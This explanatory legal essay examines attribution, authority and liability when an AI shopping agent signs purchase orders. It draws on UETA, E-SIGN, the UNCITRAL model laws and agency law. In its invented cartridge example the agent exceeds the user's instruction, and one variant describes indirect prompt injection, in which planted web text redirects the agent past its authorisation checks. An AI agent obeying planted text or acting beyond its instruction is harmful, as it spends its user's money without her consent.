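# Who is legally bound when a cryptographically identified AI agent acts

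## What does it mean to identify an AI agent, and to be bound by what it does?

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal through a series of steps without a person directing each one. In commerce, agents search for products, compare offers, accept sellers' terms, place orders and pay. Many sign their messages with a cryptographic key so that recipients can check where the messages came from. When a purchase goes wrong, somebody has to work out whether the contract binds anyone, and if so, whom. To be bound means to owe what the contract requires, which for a buyer is the price. The rules, most of which predate AI agents, come from contract law, the law of agency (which governs people who act on behalf of others), statutes on electronic commerce and the rules of payment systems.

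### How an agent buys something

Three parties matter when an agent makes a purchase. The user is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The provider is the company that builds the agent or runs it as a service. The counterparty is the other party to the transaction, typically a seller, who may also use an agent.

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026 for some of its paying US subscribers, is a current example. The agent chooses the goods. The user then reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*). Each approval records what the user allowed the agent to buy. The card network then issues a payment token, a stand-in with its own card number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the seller sees the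 real card.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents the security check on every purchase as a distinguishing feature. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), however, the company expects users eventually to delegate purchases without approving each one, within limits on spending, category or time period. Wagman (2026) welcomes that change in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, arguing that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only "a faster checkout button".

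The change matters legally because, without approval at the checkout, the human only writes an instruction and doesn't review the basket or its price before the program buys. US statute law calls such a program an "electronic agent". The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that the term covers automated means that start an action or respond to a message without an individual's review. The definition also covers many systems that don't use AI, such as automated stock ordering. An agent that stops for the user's fingerprint before buying fits the definition less neatly, at least at the moment of purchase.

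### Why the software is not a party

The parties to a contract have to be legal persons. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) traces the usual definition to the American jurist John Chipman Gray, who defined a person as a subject of legal rights and duties. This definition doesn't depend on biology, so corporations, municipalities and ships all count. A rival account, by the legal scholar Visa Kurki, treats personhood as a bundle of separate capacities, none of which is essential. A purchase requires two of them, the competence to make contracts and the capacity to bear liability.

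Under either theory, a legislature could give those capacities to software. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* notes that some scholars think agents may need a status like a corporation's as an incentive to behave productively and safely. But no US law has conferred that status, and several states have moved to prevent it. Idaho's legislature barred personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah's did so in 2024. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms and software programs from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts North Dakota as a fourth state, though Liebman points out that legislators there removed the prohibition from the bill and passed only a general definition of "person".

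English law reaches the same result without a special statute. Lavy, Munden and colleagues set out the position for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal group, in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports their view that an AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot owe duties or be liable.

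A seller with an unpaid invoice therefore cannot sue the AI agent. Any obligation that the purchase creates must fall on the user, the provider or some other person or company, and if it falls on none of them there is no contract. The word "agent" can mislead here, because in agency law it means a person who acts for another person, the principal. Unlike a program, a human agent who goes beyond the principal's orders can be sued for it.

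### Keys, signatures and certificates

A digital signature depends on a pair of linked numbers. The holder keeps one of them, the private key, secret and gives out the other, the public key, freely. Signing software combines the private key with a message to produce the signature. Anyone who has the public key can then run a check:

Verify(public key, message, signature) → true or false

A result of "true" shows that someone or something with the use of the matching private key signed exactly this message.

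A small example of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, might use the public key (33, 3) and the private key 7. To sign the message 4, the holder raises 4 to the 7th power and takes the remainder after division by 33. Since 4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16, the signature is 16. Anyone can check it by raising 16 to the 3rd power and taking the remainder again. Since 16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4, the result is 4, which matches the message. If somebody changes the message to 5 but keeps the signature, the check still produces 4, so it fails. An outsider could work out the private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, so real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which are meant to be infeasible to factor. Real systems also sign a hash of the message, a short fingerprint that changes if a single character of the text does.

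This arithmetic does not show who holds the key. To connect a key with a person or company, a verifier usually relies on a certificate, which is a statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder. An organisation that the verifier already trusts signs the certificate with its own key. The certificate is only as reliable as that organisation's check of the applicant's identity.

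Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, prefer identifiers derived from the public key, with no central registrar, because people can copy and retire agents faster than a registrar could track them. Whoever controls the private key can prove ownership of such an identifier by signing. But the proof only connects messages to a key, so a separate signed credential has to connect the key to somebody a court could summon.

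It is also unclear what a key identifies when it identifies an "agent". *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates four things: the trained model, a particular configuration of it with its prompt and tools, a single running copy, and an authorisation from a human or an organisation. One configuration may run as thousands of copies at once. For a seller who wants to be paid, the authorisation matters most, because only it leads back to a principal with legal standing.

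The language model does not always do the signing. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a scheme in which the software of the company that deploys the agent hashes each output and signs the record. In that scheme, "the agent signed" means that the company's server signed what the model produced. Many agents have no key pair at all. Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, which work like a common password, and that only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right.

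### From the user's key to the agent's

A user who wants an agent to act alone can give it its own key and sign a machine-readable statement, called a mandate, of what that key may do. The mandate names the agent's public key and sets limits, such as a maximum sum, a class of sellers and an expiry date. Ramil and colleagues use a time-limited credential to link the human's key to the agent's.

Payment companies have started to work this way. *Provable Authority* (2026) reports that Google's Agent Payments Protocol expresses the user's authorisation as signed mandates and uses a hash to tie them to the contents of a transaction. *Mandato* (2026) goes further legally by proposing to anchor signed mandates in the qualified signature services that EU law already regulates.

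An agent may in turn delegate part of a job to another agent. Otsuka and colleagues give the rule that each step in such a chain must narrow the permissions. An agent with $1,000 to spend on office supplies could pass on $80 for ink, but not $5,000 for furniture. They also note that no standard for checking a chain of several steps is in use yet.

### Twenty ink cartridges

The following purchase is invented. A consumer tells her agent to buy 2 ink cartridges for at most $80. Some months earlier she signed a mandate that lets the agent's key spend up to $1,000 at office suppliers. The agent orders 20 cartridges for $800 and signs the order with its key. The seller's computer then runs its checks:

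1. The consumer's public key verifies the signature on the mandate.
2. The mandate names the agent's public key, has not expired, and she has not revoked it.
3. The agent's public key verifies the signature on the order.
4. The seller is an office supplier, and $800 is less than $1,000.

Every check succeeds, and the seller ships 20 cartridges. The price per cartridge is the $40 the buyer had in mind, so it doesn't look odd. Her instruction, which specified 2 cartridges and $80, was given to her agent in ordinary language, and the seller had no way to check it.

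The way the 2 became 20 doesn't affect the signatures, but it may matter a great deal legally. There are four variants.

| Variant | What she typed | Who placed the order | Where the 20 came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Misreading | 2 cartridges, at most $80 | Her agent | The agent misread her |
| (b) Planted text | 2 cartridges, at most $80 | Her agent | Text that a stranger had planted on a web page misled the agent |
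| (c) Stolen key | 2 cartridges, at most $80 | A thief with a copy of the agent's private key | The thief chose it |
| (d) Typing error | 20 cartridges, with no price limit | Her agent | She meant to type 2 |

Security researchers call the attack in variant (b) indirect prompt injection. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* points out that the planted text can change an agent's behaviour after every authorisation check has succeeded.

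### Which key, whose act, with what permission, at whose cost

People who discuss purchases like this one often ask who is "responsible", and so run together four questions that can have different answers.

Authentication establishes which key signed. In all four variants, including the theft, the seller learns within milliseconds that the agent's key signed an order for 20.

Attribution is the legal step of treating the order as a particular person's act. If the consumer's agent placed the order, it would naturally be attributed to her, and statutes on electronic commerce address why. In variant (c) neither she nor her agent did anything, so a rule that attributed the thief's order to her would need a further reason, perhaps that she or her provider guarded the key badly.

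Authority is the power to bind a principal. Lawyers distinguish actual authority, which the principal really granted, from apparent authority, which the principal led the counterparty to believe existed. In the example, the $800 order was within the $1,000 mandate, but in variants (a) and (b) it far exceeded the $80 instruction. The seller saw only the mandate. Wagman writes of the general problem that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." A better mandate system could check orders against the mandate more reliably. *Provable Authority*, for example, describes a protocol that checks limits on single purchases and on running totals before each transaction goes through. Such a system could not check the order against the instruction unless someone had put the $80 into the mandate.

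Liability determines who finally bears a loss, who may not be the person to whom the act is attributed. For example, the consumer might owe the seller $800 but have a claim against the provider for the same amount. Wagman lists five parties who could bear such a loss: a user who gave unclear instructions, the company whose model misinterpreted them, a seller whose agent persuaded the user's agent to accept a worse deal, the platform that ranked the offers, and the payment company that transferred the money.

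*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility among some of them according to who is best placed to prevent or control the risk. Providers would be responsible for "out-of-scope execution", and account holders for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding required warnings. Whether this protects the consumer in variant (a) depends on whether the scope was the mandate or the instruction. The proposal can allocate the loss only after someone has settled that question of authority.

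Wagman adds that no rule decides among the candidates today, and Otsuka and colleagues likewise find no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. Both are right that nobody has written a rule for this particular case, but courts can still apply existing law. SCL reports the UK taskforce's conclusion that contract, negligence, product liability and other existing doctrines can largely deal with harm from AI, and the Future of Privacy Forum takes a similar view of US statutes on electronic transactions. A court would have to decide a case like the 20 cartridges, even if applying an old rule led to an unwelcome or uncertain result. Providers write terms that disclaim responsibility for what passes between user and merchant, though some courts may decline to enforce the broadest of these terms.

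### Two meanings of non-repudiation

The term non-repudiation causes much of the confusion between these questions, because cryptographers and lawyers mean different things by it.

In cryptography, identifying an agent means having evidence, which an outsider can check, that a particular key signed a particular message. This evidence is better than a shared password. If the buyer and the seller both know the password, either could have written the order, and a judge cannot tell which one did. A seller who holds only the public key could not have forged the buyer's signature.

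In law, non-repudiation is a much stronger idea: a person cannot deny the act. Establishing that from cryptographic evidence also requires a link from the key to a person, a reason to treat what the key signed as that person's act, and the absence of any defence such as mistake or lack of authority. The cryptography does not establish any of these. Ramil and colleagues do not address this gap. They list an owner who disclaims an agent's actions as a threat to their system, and their remedy is a signed delegation that creates "non-repudiable liability". The delegation would be good evidence that the owner's key empowered the agent's key, but whether the owner is liable for what the agent did next is a legal question, and the owner may have a good defence.

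In variant (c), the signature is valid, and the consumer who denies placing the order is telling the truth. Extra signatures help with some thefts. The scheme in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* requires the delegating party to countersign each new delegation, so a thief who has only the subordinate agent's key cannot create one. The cartridge thief doesn't need a new delegation, because the consumer's own mandate already covers $800 at an office supplier.

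## Whose act is it in law when software makes a contract?

When the seller asks for its $800, the consumer may reply that a program ordered the 20 cartridges, not her. The program cannot owe money, so a court has to decide whether the order counts as her act. Legislators have written rules on this question since the 1990s, when companies' computers were already sending each other orders that no employee had read. Most of these rules attribute the order to the person who uses the software, but they do so for different reasons, which matter when someone else wrote the program, a thief sent the message, or the software made a choice nobody foresaw.

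### The 1996 model law and the programmed computer

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts treaties and model laws. A model law is a template that binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. More than 90 states have enacted the Model Law on Electronic Commerce of 1996, which UNCITRAL (1999) published with a guide to each article. Its drafters mainly had in mind electronic data interchange, in which one company's computer sends orders in a standard format to another's, usually under a prior agreement between the two companies.

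Under article 13, a message counts as that of its apparent sender, whom the law calls the originator, in any of three cases:

- The originator sent it.
- Someone with authority to act for the originator sent it.
- It came from a system "programmed by, or on behalf of, the originator to operate automatically".

The last case fits a manufacturer whose staff have programmed a stock system to reorder parts. It fits the consumer's shopping agent less well, because the provider built the agent for all its customers before she signed up. Her lawyer could argue that nobody programmed it on her behalf. The seller's lawyer could answer that the provider runs the agent for her, or that her instruction about ink was a kind of programming, but both answers stretch the wording.

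Article 13 also covers impostors. UNCITRAL points out in the guide that an unauthorised person may send a message that still passes every check by code or encryption, as in variant (c), where a thief has copied the agent's key. The recipient may treat such a message as the originator's if the recipient properly applied a checking procedure the originator had agreed to in advance. The recipient may also do so if the sender got access to the means of identification through a relationship with the originator or the originator's agent, as an employee who knows the company's codes would.

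Suppose the consumer had joined a shopping platform and agreed that every order signed with her agent's key would count as hers. The seller could then charge her for the thief's 20 cartridges, unless she had reported the theft and left the seller a reasonable time to react. UNCITRAL accepted that a recipient might be able to rely on the agreed check even while knowing that the message was not genuine, because it put more weight on keeping agreed procedures dependable. If she had made no such agreement and the thief was a stranger, article 13 would not make the order hers. The model law also leaves consumer protection statutes in force, and these might release her from such an agreement.

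Many legislatures enacted only the simpler part of the article. In a note on its electronic commerce texts, UNCITRAL (2026) reports that states have not widely enacted paragraphs 3 to 6, which contain the rules on impostors, transmission errors and duplicates. The secretariat suggests this is because these paragraphs allocate risk between the parties, which goes well beyond identifying who sent a message.

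### The American "electronic agent"

American drafters did not use such presumptions. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, as a template for state legislatures, and every state except New York has adopted it. Section 2(6) defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without an individual's review. The official comment calls the electronic agent a "tool" of the person who uses it. The drafters reason that a tool has no will of its own, so the person using it is generally responsible for the results.

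Section 9(a) attributes a record or signature to a person if it was "the act of the person". The drafters count the acts of a person's human and electronic agents as that person's own. In their examples, a purchase order is a person's own whether she types her name on an emailed order, an authorised employee types it for her, or her computer issues the order by itself after receiving stock data within set limits. The drafters concede that this may look obvious, but they wanted to make sure that nobody would attribute an order to the machine.

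Section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. A person can also contract with an electronic agent, as when a customer orders a book from a website. In their comment on this section, the drafters answer an objection from traditional contract law, that a contract requires intention and no human intended this one when it was formed. They say the intention flows from the "programing and use of the machine". On that view, the consumer supplied the necessary intention when she sent her agent to buy ink, even if she was asleep when it placed the order.

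Under these sections, a court could reason in variant (a), the misreading, that her program was an electronic agent because it acted without her review, and that its acts are therefore her acts. The order for 20 cartridges would then be attributable to her, although she asked for 2. Attribution is even easier in variant (d), where she typed 20 herself. In variant (b) the order also came from her agent, but she could object that a tool under a stranger's influence is no longer the owner's tool. UETA has no express rule on that point.

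The thief in variant (c) was neither the consumer nor her electronic agent, so section 9(a) does not attribute his order to her. UETA has no counterpart to the 1996 rule, under which an impostor's message can be treated as the originator's if it passes an agreed check. A successful signature check is evidence of who acted, and the consumer may counter it with evidence of forgery.

In its introduction to the Act, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws states that the Act makes clear that the actions of machines which people program and use "will bind the user of the machine", but also that attribution is a matter for law outside the Act. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the second is closer to the operative text. Section 9 does not alter existing rules of attribution, and under section 9(b) the effect of an attributed record depends on the circumstances,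 any agreement and other law. UETA stops the consumer from arguing that the order was not hers because her computer made it, but it does not affect her other defences, including mistake.

The comments also contain an ambiguity that mattered little in 1999. The drafters contrast the machine with "the person operating or programing the machine", as if one person would do both. Their example is a car manufacturer that runs its own ordering system. But a consumer operates an AI agent that its provider programs. The introduction's statement about binding "the user" favours attributing the order to the consumer, and so does common sense, since the provider was not trying to buy ink.

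### A federal statute that borrows its answer

A year later, Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN). Its provision on electronic agents is 15 USC 7001(h). Some web pages mistakenly cite subsection (e), which covers the storage and accuracy of electronic records.

Under subsection (h), a court may not deny effect to a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in making it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not define this phrase. The provision defeats the argument that contracts are void because they are automated, but a seller who wants to hold a particular buyer to a contract has to find the rule of attribution elsewhere.

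That usually means state law. E-SIGN lets a state replace most of section 7001 by adopting UETA, and in those states the seller would turn to UETA's section 9, which also refers to existing law. New York has not adopted UETA, so there the seller would go from the federal condition directly to the state's general law of contract and agency. In either case, the statutes remove an objection to automation, and the court then applies common law. It is therefore misleading to cite E-SIGN as if it made users liable for whatever their agents do.

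### The 2005 convention and the rejected analogy with agency

In 2005 the United Nations adopted a treaty on electronic communications in international contracts. It applies to contracts between parties with places of business in different countries and excludes purchases for personal or household use, so it would not cover the consumer's ink. It could cover a company that used an agent to order ink from abroad.

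Article 12 of UNCITRAL's *2005 Electronic Contracts Convention* bars discrimination against contracts made by automated message systems. As UNCITRAL summarises it, these contracts are enforceable even when no natural person reviewed the systems' individual actions. The article does not name the person who is bound. According to the convention's explanatory note, an automatically generated message should count as originating from the person or company on whose behalf the system is operated. The test in the 1996 law was on whose behalf the system was programmed. A test based on operation suits a buyer who uses software that others wrote.

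According to the note, UNCITRAL's drafters used the term "electronic agent" for convenience but considered the analogy with a human sales agent inappropriate, because agency law sometimes limits a principal's liability for an agent's faulty behaviour. They did not want those limits to apply to computers. As a general principle, the person on whose behalf a computer was programmed should be responsible for every message it generated. The American drafters reached the same position by calling the electronic agent a tool. A principal may be able to disown a purchase that a human agent made against clear orders, but the owner of a malfunctioning tool cannot argue that the tool lacked authority.

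UNCITRAL had some reservations about such a strict principle. The note records an argument for softening it when a system generates erroneous messages in a way its user could not reasonably have anticipated. How much control the user had over the software might also matter. In 2005, the drafters thought these questions were too complex for a uniform rule and left them to the courts.

### Why the "operator" disappeared

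UNCITRAL returned to the subject when its member states asked it to examine artificial intelligence in contracting. Its *Report of Working Group IV (Electronic Commerce)* (2022) shows the choices behind the present rule. The delegates began with a draft that attributed a system's output to its "operator", the person who controls the system and benefits from its operation.

Some delegates wanted that definition to require both control and benefit, because otherwise a hijacker who seized control of a system would become its operator and a party to its contracts. Others replied that a hijacker may also benefit. Online platforms were another problem, because a platform company can control a system through which thousands of buyers and sellers make contracts without being a party to any of them. The group therefore dropped the word "operator" and focused on the parties to the contract instead.

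The delegates also considered an exception for erroneous output. Under one proposal, a person who had taken all reasonable measures could deny attribution when the error came from a malfunction or outside interference. The main reply was that an error may show that the output did not reflect the person's will, but it doesn't change whose output it is, and contract law already has doctrines for such errors, such as mistake. An exception for automated contracts would also have treated them differently from contracts made by people, which UNCITRAL's texts try to avoid. A rule without the exception would also encourage users to prevent errors. One suggested compromise would have allowed third-party interference to prevent attribution and left malfunction to other rules of contract law. It would have separated variant (b) from variant (a), but it did not enter the final text.

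### Article 7 of the 2024 model law

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It applies to any "automated system", which is a computer system that can act without needing a natural person to review its actions or intervene. The system may be deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output, or non-deterministic, meaning the output varies within a range of probabilities. Language models are usually non-deterministic. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its guide that the drafters avoided the word "autonomous" because it might suggest that a system has a will of its own.

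Under Article 7, any procedure the parties have agreed on for attributing a system's actions takes priority. They may have agreed on it in a contract with each other or by accepting a platform's rules. For example, a shopping platform's rules could treat every order with a valid signature from a registered agent as the registered user's order. The signature would then get most of its legal force from those rules.

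If there is no agreed procedure, the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", meaning to carry out the action. UNCITRAL describes this as the person with the strongest link to the action, and a court must identify that person objectively from all the circumstances. The guide lists five factors that may be relevant, set out below with the facts of the misread order.

| Factor in the guide | The consumer | The provider |
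|---|---|---|
| Who deployed the system | She sent the agent to buy ink | It runs the agent as a service |
| Who controlled the operating parameters and the action | She gave the instruction and set the $1,000 limit | It chose the model and its safeguards |
| Who gets the benefit or value | She receives the cartridges | It earns a fee at most |
| Nature and purpose of the contract | A purchase of supplies for her printer | It does not need the goods |
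| Trade usages and the parties' past practice | Earlier orders through the agent, if she paid for them, would count against her | It would matter if the provider usually bought in its own name |

Control is the only one of the five factors on which the provider has a serious claim to be the closer party, and it is unlikely to outweigh the other four. Under the guide, the order can be attributed to the consumer even if she was unaware of the individual operations that followed from her instruction, and her actual state of mind is irrelevant. Article 7(3) also bars a court from refusing attribution "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected". The order for 20 cartridges is hers because her agent placed it, even though it was unexpected.

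The words "sole ground" leave some room for argument in variant (b). A consumer whose agent obeyed planted text can point to a stranger's interference as well as her own surprise, but she still deployed the agent and would still receive the ink. UNCITRAL also lists third-party interference among the causes of unexpected output covered by article 8, an optional provision on when the other party may not rely on such output. Article 8 presupposes that the action has already been attributed to someone, which suggests that the order is still the consumer's, although the planted text affects what the seller may claim.

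Article 7 helps much less with the stolen key. It is meant to attribute a system's output to a person rather than to the system, not to settle which person sent a message, which UNCITRAL treats as a matter of authentication. If the thief used his own program to place the order, he is the person who used a system for that purpose. If he typed the order by hand, no automated system acted and the article does not apply. Only an agreed procedure could attribute his order to her, and even then a consumer protection statute might override the agreement.

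The article's last paragraph separates attribution from its consequences. Attributing the order to the consumer is normally a first step towards making her pay, but other law determines whether she is liable. Article 7 also does not displace the law of agency, since a person may use a system on behalf of someone else. If an office assistant uses an AI agent to buy ink for her employer, article 7 may attribute the order to the assistant, and agency law then determines whether the employer is bound. Nor does the article affect a user's claim against the provider for faulty design or operation.

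### Where the rules apply

The UN General Assembly recommended the 2024 law to all states in December 2024. It has legal force only in countries that enact it, and UNCITRAL (2026) publishes a table of the states that have adopted each of its texts. Uptake of the older electronic commerce laws has been uneven. UNCITRAL's secretariat is now preparing a single consolidated text, in which the 2024 rule might replace the 1996 language about programmed systems and might also become the default for automated messages unrelated to contracts.

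Courts can attribute a program's message to a person or company without any such statute. The EU's Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000 obliges member states to let people make contracts electronically, but it has no rule about whose act a program's message is, so national contract law supplies one. In 2012 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided a dispute over an airline booking in which the customer had entered "still unknown", in German, as the second passenger's name. The court held that the person or company using a computer system makes the declaration, not the system. It interpreted the customer's entry as a human recipient could reasonably understand it, even though only software had read it.

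English courts similarly consider how a person's conduct would appear to a reasonable person in the other party's position. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the Court of Appeal found a contract between a motorist and a car park company although the motorist had dealt only with an automatic ticket machine. Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of such a machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready for use. The same reasoning can apply to a buyer who sends out an agent with a mandate and a means of payment. Because the test is what she led sellers to believe, a court need not decide whether the agent is a tool or something else.

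This flexibility makes it harder to trade across borders. Kern argues in *From Code to Consent* that national laws on machine-made declarations are not harmonised and that their differences impede international trade. A seller with customers in thirty countries has to take legal advice on each country's law to be sure of the answer, even if it turns out to be the same in all of them.

### Does a rule for tools cover a system that chooses?

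UETA's drafters assumed that an electronic agent could act only within the limits of its preset programming. But they thought it conceivable that, during the life of the Act, artificial intelligence would produce agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically". Drawing on a 1996 article by Tom Allen and Robin Widdison, they imagined computers that learn from experience and devise new instructions for themselves. If that happened, they wrote, courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. UNCITRAL later included almost the same passage in its explanatory note to the 2005 convention, still treating such agents as a theoretical possibility.

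AI agents now choose products, sellers and quantities that nobody specified in advance. On one reading, this changes nothing about attribution. The definition in section 2(6) does not require preset programming. It covers a program that someone uses and that acts without an individual's review, and an agent that plans its own purchases meets both conditions more clearly than an automatic reordering system does. The comment about future systems then supports keeping them within the definition. This reading also prevents users from keeping the good deals their agents make and disowning the rest. If an order were not the user's, it would usually be nobody's, because the software has no legal personality and the provider did not want the goods.

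The opposite reading starts from the drafters' reasons. They held the person using a tool responsible because the tool has no volition, and they located intention in the programming and use of the machine. A user who types one sentence into a system built by someone else has programmed very little, and she may not have chosen the particular order. Some delegates made this point in UNCITRAL's working group in 2022. They thought the draft rule on attribution was adequate for automated systems but not for autonomous ones, and one concern was that courts might enforce terms beyond anything the parties had predicted. Kern likewise finds that the commission's older texts "fall short on AI's autonomy". On this view, the American comment about recognising "new capabilities" could even support treating an autonomous agent more like a human agent, whose principal is not bound by everything the agent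 does.

Case law has not settled the matter. The best-known decision on contracts made by programs is *B2C2 v Quoine*, a 2020 Singapore Court of Appeal case about currency trades between automated systems. The delegates noted that the judges disagreed about which principles to apply, but that none doubted a valid contract existed. However, the trading programs in that case were deterministic, and the majority looked to what their programmer had known when writing them. That method is hard to apply to a language model, whose developers did not write a rule for buying ink. While working on the 2024 law, UNCITRAL considered a provision that would have determined a party's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances of its use, but decided to leave the question to judges.

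The objection is strongest against the 1996 law, whose wording depends on programming. It is weaker against UETA, where preset programming appears only in the comments, and weaker still against the 2024 law, which expressly includes non-deterministic systems. The objection also tends to confuse attribution with consent. A user may have a good reason not to pay for something she did not choose, but she can raise it under the law of mistake or authority and still accept that her own agent placed the order.

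Even under the 2024 wording, much depends on how a court describes "that purpose". The consumer used her agent to order ink, but not specifically to order 20 cartridges. The guide favours the broader description, since the user need not know of each operation and surprise alone is no defence. If the agent had booked her a hotel room instead, nobody would have used it for that purpose, unless the purpose were described simply as "buying things". A court looking for the strongest link would probably still attribute the booking to her because she deployed the agent and the room is in her name, although it could not point to any request she had made for a room.

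## Is the user bound when the agent exceeds its instructions?

Even if the order for 20 cartridges counts as the consumer's own, she has an obvious defence, because she asked for 2 and gave permission to spend $80, not $800. If she had sent a human assistant to buy the ink, the law of agency would largely settle whether she was bound. Lawyers disagree about whether that law applies to software, but nearly all argue by comparison with the human case.

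### The same purchase by a human assistant

American lawyers usually take the rules from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow although it is not legislation. According to Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an agent has actual authority when, at the time of acting, the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal communicated, that the principal wants the act done. An agent who honestly misunderstands the principal may therefore still have actual authority. For example, if an employer says "get some ink", an assistant may have actual authority to buy 4 cartridges even if the employer had 2 in mind. But if the employer says "2 cartridges, at most $80", the assistant cannot reasonably believe that the employer wants 20.

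Apparent authority exists when the seller reasonably believes the assistant has authority and can trace that belief to something the employer said or did. Suppose the assistant carries a letter signed by the employer that permits purchases of up to $1,000 at office suppliers. A seller who has read the letter and doesn't know about the $80 limit can hold the employer to a contract for 20 cartridges. The employer's remedy is against the assistant for disobeying orders.

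If the seller has only the assistant's assurances, without the letter or some similar sign from the employer, the employer owes nothing. The seller can then sue the assistant, because the law treats people who claim to act for someone else as promising that they have authority to do so.

A principal can also approve an unauthorised purchase afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Conduct such as using the goods can count as approval, but the principal must know the material facts and must accept the whole transaction or none of it. An employer who finds 20 cartridges in the box and uses them over the next year has probably ratified the order. An employer who wants to keep 2 and return 18 is proposing a new deal, which the seller may refuse.

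Estoppel covers some cases in which the principal gave no sign of authority. A person who carelessly lets a seller believe that a stranger is buying on her account may be liable if the seller acts on that belief. In variant (c), this would be the seller's best argument against a consumer who left her agent's private key where a thief could copy it.

### Why a program is not an agent in agency law

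Section 1.04, comment e, of the Restatement requires an agent to be a person, capable of having rights and duties, and continues: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the legal consequences for the user are the same as for the malfunction of any other instrument. Kleinberger's textbook on agency law (2011) also excludes machines and programs, even those that serve as intermediaries. Some commentary on AI agents nevertheless cites the Restatement as if it already classed programs as agents.

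The exclusion follows from the definition of agency, a relationship by consent in which one person agrees to act for another, under the other's control, and owes loyalty in return. A program cannot agree to any of this, and the threat of a lawsuit or dismissal gives it no reason to obey.

A company can agree, however, and Kleinberger counts corporations and limited liability companies among possible agents. If the provider undertakes to buy things on its customers' behalf, it may be the consumer's legal agent, with the software as its tool. The rules for the human assistant would then apply directly. The provider would have exceeded its actual authority by ordering 20, but the mandate would give it apparent authority, so the consumer would owe the seller $800. She would have a claim against the provider for disregarding her instruction. Providers can deny in their terms that they act for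 anyone, but courts look at what the parties agreed to do and not only at the label.

### The software as a tool

If the provider is not the consumer's agent, then under the Restatement the AI agent is simply her tool, and the tool was faulty. People who hold this view, including the drafters of the American and UN texts on electronic contracts, reason that she chose the tool and benefits from it, so she should bear the risk that it goes wrong. On this view, she owes the seller $800 in variant (a), where the agent misread her instructions. This saves the seller from having to find out what she typed and the court from having to decide what a language model "believed".

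Comment e is less absolute than this. It equates programs with other instruments, and courts have disagreed about who bears the loss when an instrument garbles a message. In the English case *Henkel v Pape* (1870), a buyer who had earlier discussed taking 50 rifles telegraphed for three. The telegraph clerk sent "the" instead of "three", and the seller shipped 50. The court held the buyer to three, because the clerk had authority to transmit only the message the buyer gave him. In *Ayer v Western Union* (1887), a telegraph company dropped the word "ten" from an offer to sell wooden laths at "two ten", which cut the price by ten cents per thousand. Maine's highest court held the seller to the lower price, reasoning that the person who chooses the telegraph should bear its errors and then claim against the telegraph company.

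Under the reasoning in *Ayer*, the consumer pays for 20 cartridges and seeks compensation from her provider. Under *Henkel*, she could argue that the program had permission only to pass on an order for 2. The comparison is imperfect because a telegraph clerk has no discretion and she wanted her agent to exercise some, but she let it choose only the seller and the brand, not the quantity. The $1,000 mandate is a bigger problem for her argument, because the rifle buyer in *Henkel* had signed nothing similar.

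### Authority by analogy

A second group of writers would apply the rules on authority to software even though it is not a person. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued for this in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), pointing out that Roman slaves made contracts for their masters despite having no legal personality. On this view, the user must honour only purchases within the authority that a counterparty could reasonably infer the agent had.

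In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) separate an AI system's legal status from questions of attribution and governance. They conclude that attribution through agency achieves the practical results people want from AI personhood, without its moral implications. They also propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional.

In variant (a), the analogy does not help the consumer, because the seller inferred the agent's authority from a mandate she had signed and had no reason to doubt it. The analogy would help her more if the agent had ordered 2,000 cartridges for a home address under a mandate with no upper limit. A sensible seller would query that order if a human assistant placed it, so a court applying the analogy could find the seller's belief in the agent's authority unreasonable.

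A human agent would have to pay the seller, but the seller cannot sue a program, so the analogy fails here. Unless the provider pays in the assistant's place, the seller bears a loss it could not have prevented. UNCITRAL's drafters had this kind of result in mind when they rejected the comparison with agency in 2005. Sellers could partly protect themselves by refusing orders that arrive without a mandate, which would give users a reason to write accurate mandates.

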